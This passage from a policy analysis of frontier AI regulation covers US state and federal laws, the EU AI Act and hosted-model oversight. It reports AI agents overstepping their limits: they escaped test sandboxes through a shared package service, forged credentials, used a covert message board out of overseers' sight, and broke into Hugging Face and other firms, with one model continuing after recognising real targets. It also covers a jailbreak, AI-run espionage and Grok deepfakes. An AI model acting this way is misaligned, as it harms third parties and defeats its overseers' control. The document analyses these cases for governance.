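Large developers must also file a statement with the state identifying themselves and their main owners. A penalty of $1,000 a day applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required statement. A host in Manhattan that runs someone else's model probably has no duty to file, despite this broad wording, because only large frontier *developers* have to file and the act never defines a large frontier model. If harm occurs, the act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible, which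 could include a host or modifier.

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier law should apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI may create new dangers, such as systems that deceive their developers or help people make biological weapons. Nobody yet knows how large these dangers are, so a law's main task for now is to help the government and the public find out.
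2. Rules on uses put the burden on the many firms that adopt AI, and can miss dangers that arise while a developer is still training a model.
3. Rules on models need a measurable sign of danger. Training compute is the best one available, but it is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.
4. Much of the risk depends on what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its secrets, watches for sabotage by insiders and combines models with other software.
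5. Only about five to ten American companies work at the frontier. American law has long regulated large companies in fields such as finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.
6. A frontier law should therefore apply to any company above a certain size, measured for example by its yearly spending on AI research or computing power.

There is good evidence that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to work on a question, which training compute doesn't measure. Training compute is also difficult to count, because a law has to specify whether to include failed training runs or the computing that produced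 artificial training data. If two states count differently, the same model may be covered in one and not in the other.

The point about the company as a whole is convincing for internal use, where the model, the staff and the security all belong to one developer, but less convincing after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model, but a small firm that rents the model can also write that software. A law that applied only to large developers wouldn't cover that firm.

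SB 53 sets its thresholds by both the model's compute and the company's revenue. Spending would be a better test than revenue because it would cover a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing. A Michigan bill comes closer to this and, according to CSIS, would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over the previous 12 months.

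But small and foreign firms also build capable models. When Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models were below SB 53's compute threshold, although a US government centre had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

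A spending test would cover a large foreign developer, but it would have no practical effect if the company had no office or sales in the state. It would not cover a small firm that built on published weights. There is still good reason to start with the largest developers, because they usually reach a dangerous capability first and their reports give governments some warning of what others will soon be able to do. But the warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides a way to stop a small or foreign developer from publishing a model with that capability.

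### The federal position

Congress could override these state laws, and the White House wants it to. On 20 March 2026 the administration published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, states would keep their powers over consumer protection and government purchasing under the framework, but could not regulate model development or make developers liable for misuse by third parties. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

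A ban on regulating development would probably end SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bar on liability would also affect ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes a published model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal if he were found, but it couldn't use state law to make the developer pay, however carelessly the developer had tested the model. The bar is easiest to defend where the developer could not have foreseen or prevented the misuse, and much harder to defend if the developer also ran the service and ignored the criminal's requests in its logs.

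The administration became more worried about powerful models after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the White House considered some form of government review before release. The June executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government pre-release access to models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

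Early access lets officials look for dangerous capabilities while the developer can still hold the model back. But a developer can decline to take part, and a voluntary arrangement doesn't by itself let officials block a release. The government has pressured developers in other ways, including a June order under export control law that restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, stated that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the government can block models without the published tests or rights of appeal that a statute could provide.

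Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. A draft bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

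According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws too, but would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block would be most useful just before a developer published a model's weights. If the duty of care covered foreseeable changes by other people, it would bring back much of SB 1047's rule on derivatives. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

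## AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had got out of a test environment and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had been testing how good their models were at hacking. The agents weren't part of a public service and no user had asked them to attack anyone, so nobody would have been responsible under a law on service providers. The developers had the models and the logs, and could stop the tests.

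### OpenAI's test and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can affect. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than a public model to measure what it could do.

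The sandboxes could reach one shared service, which installed software packages. Agents exploited flaws in that service to get onto the internet, and also used it as a message board to share discoveries. When stuck on a task, some looked for the answer on other companies' systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
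| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet; around this time an OpenAI team observes forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity crashes the package service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents regain internet access |
| 9 July | An agent enters an application that a customer runs on the cloud platform Modal |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
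| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. The Modal customer's application was connected to the project behind ExploitGym, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After the first announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the model had also used exposed account details to store and pass on data through at least four other services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

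Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI had the logs that connected it to a test. OpenAI issued its alert three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The radio station WDEZ reports that OpenAI detected the activity only after it had been contained and reported to the FBI.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The company also had software that reads agents' written reasoning and flags misconduct, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

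In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A regulator who tested only the public product would therefore have seen much less of the danger.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

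The tests required the model, Claude, to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared the fictional company's name. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
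- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including a security company's scanner, and Claude used credentials from there to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

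On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make the model behave as intended. That description is reasonable for the open internet connection, but less so for what some of the models did next. In all four runs against the first company, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness later became Anthropic's main concern.

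A fourth incident happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. Anthropic's July review had missed a batch of test sessions, which the company identified only in August. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic notified the affected parties but hasn't named them.

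Irregular could also have prevented these incidents by checking the internet connection. But the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 place their duties on the developer, which must therefore supervise its contractors. Anthropic accepts this in practice, as it says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Other developers have had similar incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an NPR report from August about a Meta AI that breached an outside firm during security testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) states that this year's first real-world incidents of limited loss of control all began with internal use, and involved all the leading AI companies.

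### What China's and California's laws would require

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services would not cover such a test even if a Chinese company ran it, because they exclude development that does not provide a service to the public. General cybersecurity law would still apply to a break-in, and the 2026 measures on ethics review might require a committee to examine the project beforehand.

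California's SB 53 covers internal use through the developer's safety framework and its regular summaries to the state. It is less clear whether these incidents also required an urgent report, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and neither company described any deaths or injuries.

The other possible ground is that the agents deceived their developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials and communicated through channels they were not supposed to have, which a prosecutor might call deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could reply that its agents did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe as the act defines it.

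Neither OpenAI's August account nor Anthropic's July account mentions a report to California. Either company may still have filed one, and the summaries on internal use aren't public. New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force.

### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act does not expressly state whether it covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines the arguments on both sides. Pistillo wrote it before the incidents became public, but whether the Act covers them depends on the same articles.

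| Provision | Reading that leaves the tests out | Reading that brings them in |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), on scope | The Act covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market | It also covers AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying one for its own use in the EU |
| Article 3(63), defining a general-purpose model | The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before marketing them | Under Recital 97, a model counts as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service |
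| Article 2(6), on scientific research | Systems and models for scientific research are exempt | The exemption applies only if scientific research is the sole purpose, and Recital 25 keeps other systems used in research within the Act |
| Article 2(8), on earlier testing | Research, testing and development before marketing or service are exempt | The exemption ends when the company starts using the system internally, and it never covers testing in real-world conditions |
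| Article 55, on systemic risk | The duties apply only to models that the Act covers | For those models, the duty to assess risk extends to development |

(Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They help courts to interpret its articles but can't override them.)

Article 2(6) looks like a weak defence for the companies. Pistillo reads it as covering research that isn't aimed at products, and OpenAI says it runs cybersecurity tests partly to choose safeguards for deployment. He also compares the article with the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research has to take place on a small scale and in controlled conditions. A sandbox with an unnoticed path to the internet hardly meets the second requirement. But Pistillo concedes that the chemicals law may be a poor guide to AI, since some scientific projects are enormous and the EU's data protection law does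 not refer to scale.

Article 2(8) is a much better defence. Even Pistillo, who argues that the Act covers most internal use, thinks testing before such use arguably falls outside it. OpenAI's research model was undergoing a test when its agents entered Hugging Face. If the company's staff were not yet using the model for other work, the Act may not apply to that model, even if Pistillo is right about internal use. The exception for real-world testing probably wouldn't change this, because neither company meant to test its model on real targets.

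The defence is weaker for a model that was already on the EU market, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model is placed on that market. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the Hugging Face break-in and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Anthropic's incidents involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as well as a research model. Whether Article 55 applied to each model could depend on the dates of its test and release.

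Location is another difficulty for the Commission. Both companies are American, and supplying a system for one's own use counts only if that use is in the EU. Pistillo suggests other ways the law could apply, for example if staff in the EU use the system or if people in the EU use its output. It would be hard to argue, though, that a company "uses" the output of an agent that is hacking it.

The exemption is defensible because regulators want developers to look for dangerous capabilities early, and developers may test less if testing brings heavy duties. But in a hacking test, a developer deliberately runs a capable model without its usual safeguards, so it should still have to keep the agents contained. Exempting the experiment from paperwork would be sensible, but the Act's wording makes it hard to do that without also exempting the developer from containing the agents.

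### The European Commission's inquiry

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) that the companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July and announced the link the next day, so the Commission could have had only about a day's notice of it. Anthropic published its incidents six days after finding them.

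The developers' duties were already in force in July, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, two weeks after OpenAI began halting the tests. If the Commission seeks a fine for what happened in July, the companies may well argue over the dates too.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing a Euronews report of 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Stanciuc adds that the Commission also wanted more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic on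 the breaches and on whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

The European Commission says it also sought advice from its panel of independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI (Cyprus News Agency, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026, citing Reuters). Two days later the Commission still said publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. A formal investigation would be the first real test of that question,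 which the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to settle.

### What a regulator learns from the developer

A duty to report incidents works only for incidents that the developer notices, and even an honest company cannot report one before then. OpenAI did not understand for weeks what its agents were doing. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident and at least six to find the one from January.

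Incidents like these often become public only after a delay. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares when incidents happened with when they became public. All the incidents below had effects outside the sandbox.

| Incident | Happened | Became public |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uploaded files so that it could cite them | October 2025 | September 2026 |
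| Agents shared information through file hosting | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| An agent leaked an API key and fabricated data | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| An OpenAI agent and an Australian statistics portal | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | July 2026 | August 2026 |

The last case shows that government testers can also lose control of an agent. These are only the incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so the true delays may be longer.

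Victims are an unreliable second source of information about these incidents. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations Anthropic reached had not. Even a victim that notices an intrusion may be unable to tell a developer's test from an ordinary criminal attack. The Record notes that Anthropic reconstructed its incidents from transcripts, the logs of what an agent did during a task. Outsiders normally can't see these, so they can't easily check whether the company's account is complete.

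Employees can tell a regulator things that their company doesn't. The European Commission has set up confidential channels through which staff and users can report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). A member of the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could in principle have used such a channel. But that person would have had to recognize how serious the access was, which the company's leaders later did not.

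The AI Office can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it has to know what to ask for. OpenAI's records from May would have looked much more important to an official in August than in June.

### Outside assessors inside the laboratories

Another way to find out more is to put outsiders in the company before anything goes wrong. The incidents led to some outside review. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, investigated the OpenAI models' behaviour and published a report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

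In the autumn both companies made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

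OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some power to redact is necessary, because a report on the Hugging Face incident could have revealed unpatched software flaws or the names of victims. But readers can't judge whether a redaction protects security or the company's reputation, because they can't see what is missing. A right to inform the authorities in confidence would usefully supplement the right to publish, since delays matter less if a regulator already has the findings.

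The comparison with bank examiners only partly holds, because bank examiners work for a public authority and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them, and a developer can choose to have none. Still, assessors with access across OpenAI might have connected what one team saw in May with the outage that another handled in July, which a regulator working from reports could not have done. But six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they will depend heavily on the company's monitoring software and on employees who tell them where to look.

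## Hosted models: detecting misuse and withdrawing access

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off. How well this works depends on who holds the records, how soon someone looks at them, and what a government can order the company to do. All three factors have mattered since 2025, in a spying campaign carried out with Anthropic's Claude, in the spread of sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and in a US government order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

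### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that some users were breaking into organisations' computers with Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

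At the busiest times, thousands of requests appeared in the logs, several a second, which is much faster than people can type. Claude received far more data than it produced in text, which suggested that it was sorting through stolen material instead of explaining things to a human reader. Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

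A single request could pass for ordinary security work. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, after the attacks had begun. Staff then spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended. They closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Closing each account immediately limits the damage but also alerts the attackers to the investigation.

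Anthropic could see more than any victim, since each target could at best see the attack on its own network. But a success recorded in the company's logs was only weak evidence of a break-in, because Claude's output sometimes included passwords that were reported as obtained but didn't work, or public information presented as a secret discovery.

Some outside security researchers doubted that Claude had done so much of the work, because they found such models too unreliable. Anthropic can't fully settle this, because it saw only what passed through Claude and had to estimate what the attackers did elsewhere. Researchers also complained that the company had published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own records. That criticism is fair, and without such indicators outsiders have had to take the attribution to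 China largely on trust.

California's SB 53 was not yet in force, and it probably wouldn't require an urgent report of a similar campaign today, because the harm would be below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Article 14 of China's 2023 rules, which requires providers to act against offending users and report them, is much closer to what Anthropic did.

Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. Malpedia, an online index of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

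### Resellers, cloud hosts and customers without logs

Anthropic could investigate the campaign because it was both the developer and the service provider, so it could see the accounts and requests and stop them.

Suppose the attackers had instead used a reseller, a firm that buys access to Claude's API and sells it to its own customers. Anthropic would still have received the requests and might have noticed their speed, but they would have arrived under the reseller's account, mixed with other customers' requests. Unless the reseller had marked which customer sent each request, Anthropic would have struggled to work out which ones belonged to the campaign. It could have cut off the reseller, but that would have cut off the reseller's other customers too. The reseller could have closed only the attackers' accounts, but it would have had little commercial reason to investigate customers who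 were paying for so much use.

When a model runs on a cloud platform, detecting misuse depends largely on who operates the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" versions on Google Cloud, and an "Anthropic hosted" version on Microsoft Foundry. These labels don't show who may read the requests. If only the cloud company could read them, Anthropic would have learned of the campaign from the host or from alerts sent by any filters it ran alongside the model. The host would have had some evidence that Anthropic lacked, such as billing details and activity on any other computers the attackers rented from it, but it might not have had staff who could recognize misuse of Claude.

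Some business customers negotiate terms under which the developer stores none of their requests. Automatic filters can still check each request as it passes, but they are least useful when every request looks harmless by itself. Under such terms, nobody could have spent ten days reconstructing the campaign, because there would have been no records.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required that customer data be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that this lets the company study and block ways around its safeguards, and admits that the policy puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. Thirty days is long enough for a ten-day investigation, but if an attack went on for two months before anyone noticed, the records of its first month would be gone. Customers continued to press for privacy,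 and Anthropic introduced new privacy safeguards for business users with its September models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

What a host or reseller must do about misuse depends largely on its contract with the developer. Developers publish usage policies that forbid hacking and other harmful uses, but a ban on misuse doesn't oblige a reseller to look for it. The contract may add that duty, but companies keep most of these contracts confidential, so outsiders generally can't tell. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require a host or reseller that hasn't trained a frontier model to monitor for misuse.

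At fairly low cost, a developer's contract with a reseller could require the reseller to attach a code to each customer's requests, keep the logs for a fixed period, and close an account when the developer showed good reason. The code needn't reveal the customer's name, so the developer could link suspicious requests from the same customer without learning who that customer was.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

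Around January 2026, users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children. The sexualised results appeared on the platform, so the misuse could be discovered without private logs. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that xAI developed Grok and that X, which has the same owner, built a version of it into its service.

The estimates of scale differ in what they count. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. DW reports three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, tens of thousands of which appeared to show children. Both estimates amount to at least 200,000 images a day.

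X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. This presumably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but subscribers could still create the same abusive images. X then announced further limits under pressure from European regulators, and by 15 January it said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The changes did not convince the European Commission. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

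Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. X and xAI could have withdrawn the feature at any time, so the main problem was that they did not do so early.

### The laws applied to Grok

Western laws on frontier AI mainly cover developers, but the main cases over Grok rely on laws on online services. These laws give X duties because of what it offers users, whether or not it trained the model. The EU has since added a ban on AI systems that make such images.

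| Law | Whom it covers | Maximum fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, with extra duties for very large platforms such as X | 6% of worldwide turnover | Investigation open since 26 January, with no decision |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, search services and pornography services | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Investigation open since 12 January, now in its decision phase |
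| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Anyone who markets, puts into service or uses a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since 2 December, too late for the January images |

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). The European Commission will assess whether X did this properly when it deployed Grok in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

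X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. She also found that one report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Her argument about scope is persuasive, because a company's assessment of its own risks is of little use if the company can leave out the riskiest product.

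The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for transparency breaches that included misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). That decision came two years after the Commission opened its first case against X, so a decision on Grok could still be some way off.

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. Ofcom found that some users who hadn't verified their age could still reach pornography on X, and the company changed its systems. In October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

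According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material. An image that Grok posts on X clearly comes under the Act. If a chatbot makes a similar image in a private conversation, whether the Act applies may depend on the chatbot's other functions, even though the person pictured has suffered much the same wrong.

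Ofcom's strongest powers are also slow to use. The regulator must go to court to disrupt a service's business or block access to it, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom must show a continuing breach, and even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require a company to take interim action in urgent cases.

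In January, pressure worked faster than formal powers, since X announced its main restrictions within ten days of Ofcom's first contact. This supports regulating the service, because the regulator knew whom to call and the company could change the product at once. But eleven months later, neither the EU nor Britain had decided whether X had broken the law. A company that cared less about its reputation, or had no assets in Europe, might have waited for a decision before changing anything.

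Britain's data protection regulator and regulators abroad also opened investigations. French prosecutors suspected that Elon Musk, X's owner, had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value, according to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites. She also cites legal claims about the developer's work, including an accusation that Grok's training data contained child abuse images and a complaint that xAI left out standard guardrails.

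The EU's new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images also covers child sexual abuse material, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Providers must build in safeguards such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A company in X's position would now have to prevent such images as well as deal with their spread.

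Enforcement will be harder against small sites made for this purpose. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites remained accessible in the EU just after the ban began. One day is too short a test, but other evidence suggests the problem will last. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based abroad, where the Digital Services Act's strongest duties don't apply.

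Shultz and colleagues also note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while new American and British rules allow 48 hours. They would place duties on app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars, which could cut off a site whose owner ignores regulators. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules before it has enforced its existing ones. She is right about X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. But for an anonymous site abroad, pressure on the companies it depends on seems more promising.

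### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either without a licence.

The letter covered exports and transfers within the United States, including "deemed exports", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a deemed export to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

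Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday and that night suspended both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and a company that buys access for its staff may not have told Anthropic who they all are. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

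Freifeld reported for Reuters on 15 June that the letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The letter didn't explain what had made that risk urgent. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

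Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. If the finding is right, the Amazon report was a poor reason for the order, because blocking Fable would have done little to keep those abilities from a foreign intelligence service.

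A better reason for caution was that only Fable's safeguards stood between the public and a model that, according to Anthropic, surpassed all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A government would then want to be able to stop access quickly, but nobody had reported such a jailbreak in June.

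### How access returned

Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June, Commerce allowed listed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.
- On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. The company said that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

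Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter with the government's help. The company says the filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which a weaker model handles instead. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

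Mythos could return first because it had few users and Anthropic knew which organisations they belonged to. Anthropic did not have this information about Fable's users. The less a company knows about its users, the more people it must cut off to obey an order aimed at some of them. Identity checks would allow narrower orders, but they would also end anonymous use and give the company, and perhaps the government, a record of who uses the model.

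### What a government can do to a hosted model

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, so an order to that company can stop all further use. The June order took effect within hours and reached users in countries whose own governments had no part in the decision. No order could have done this if Anthropic had already published the weights.

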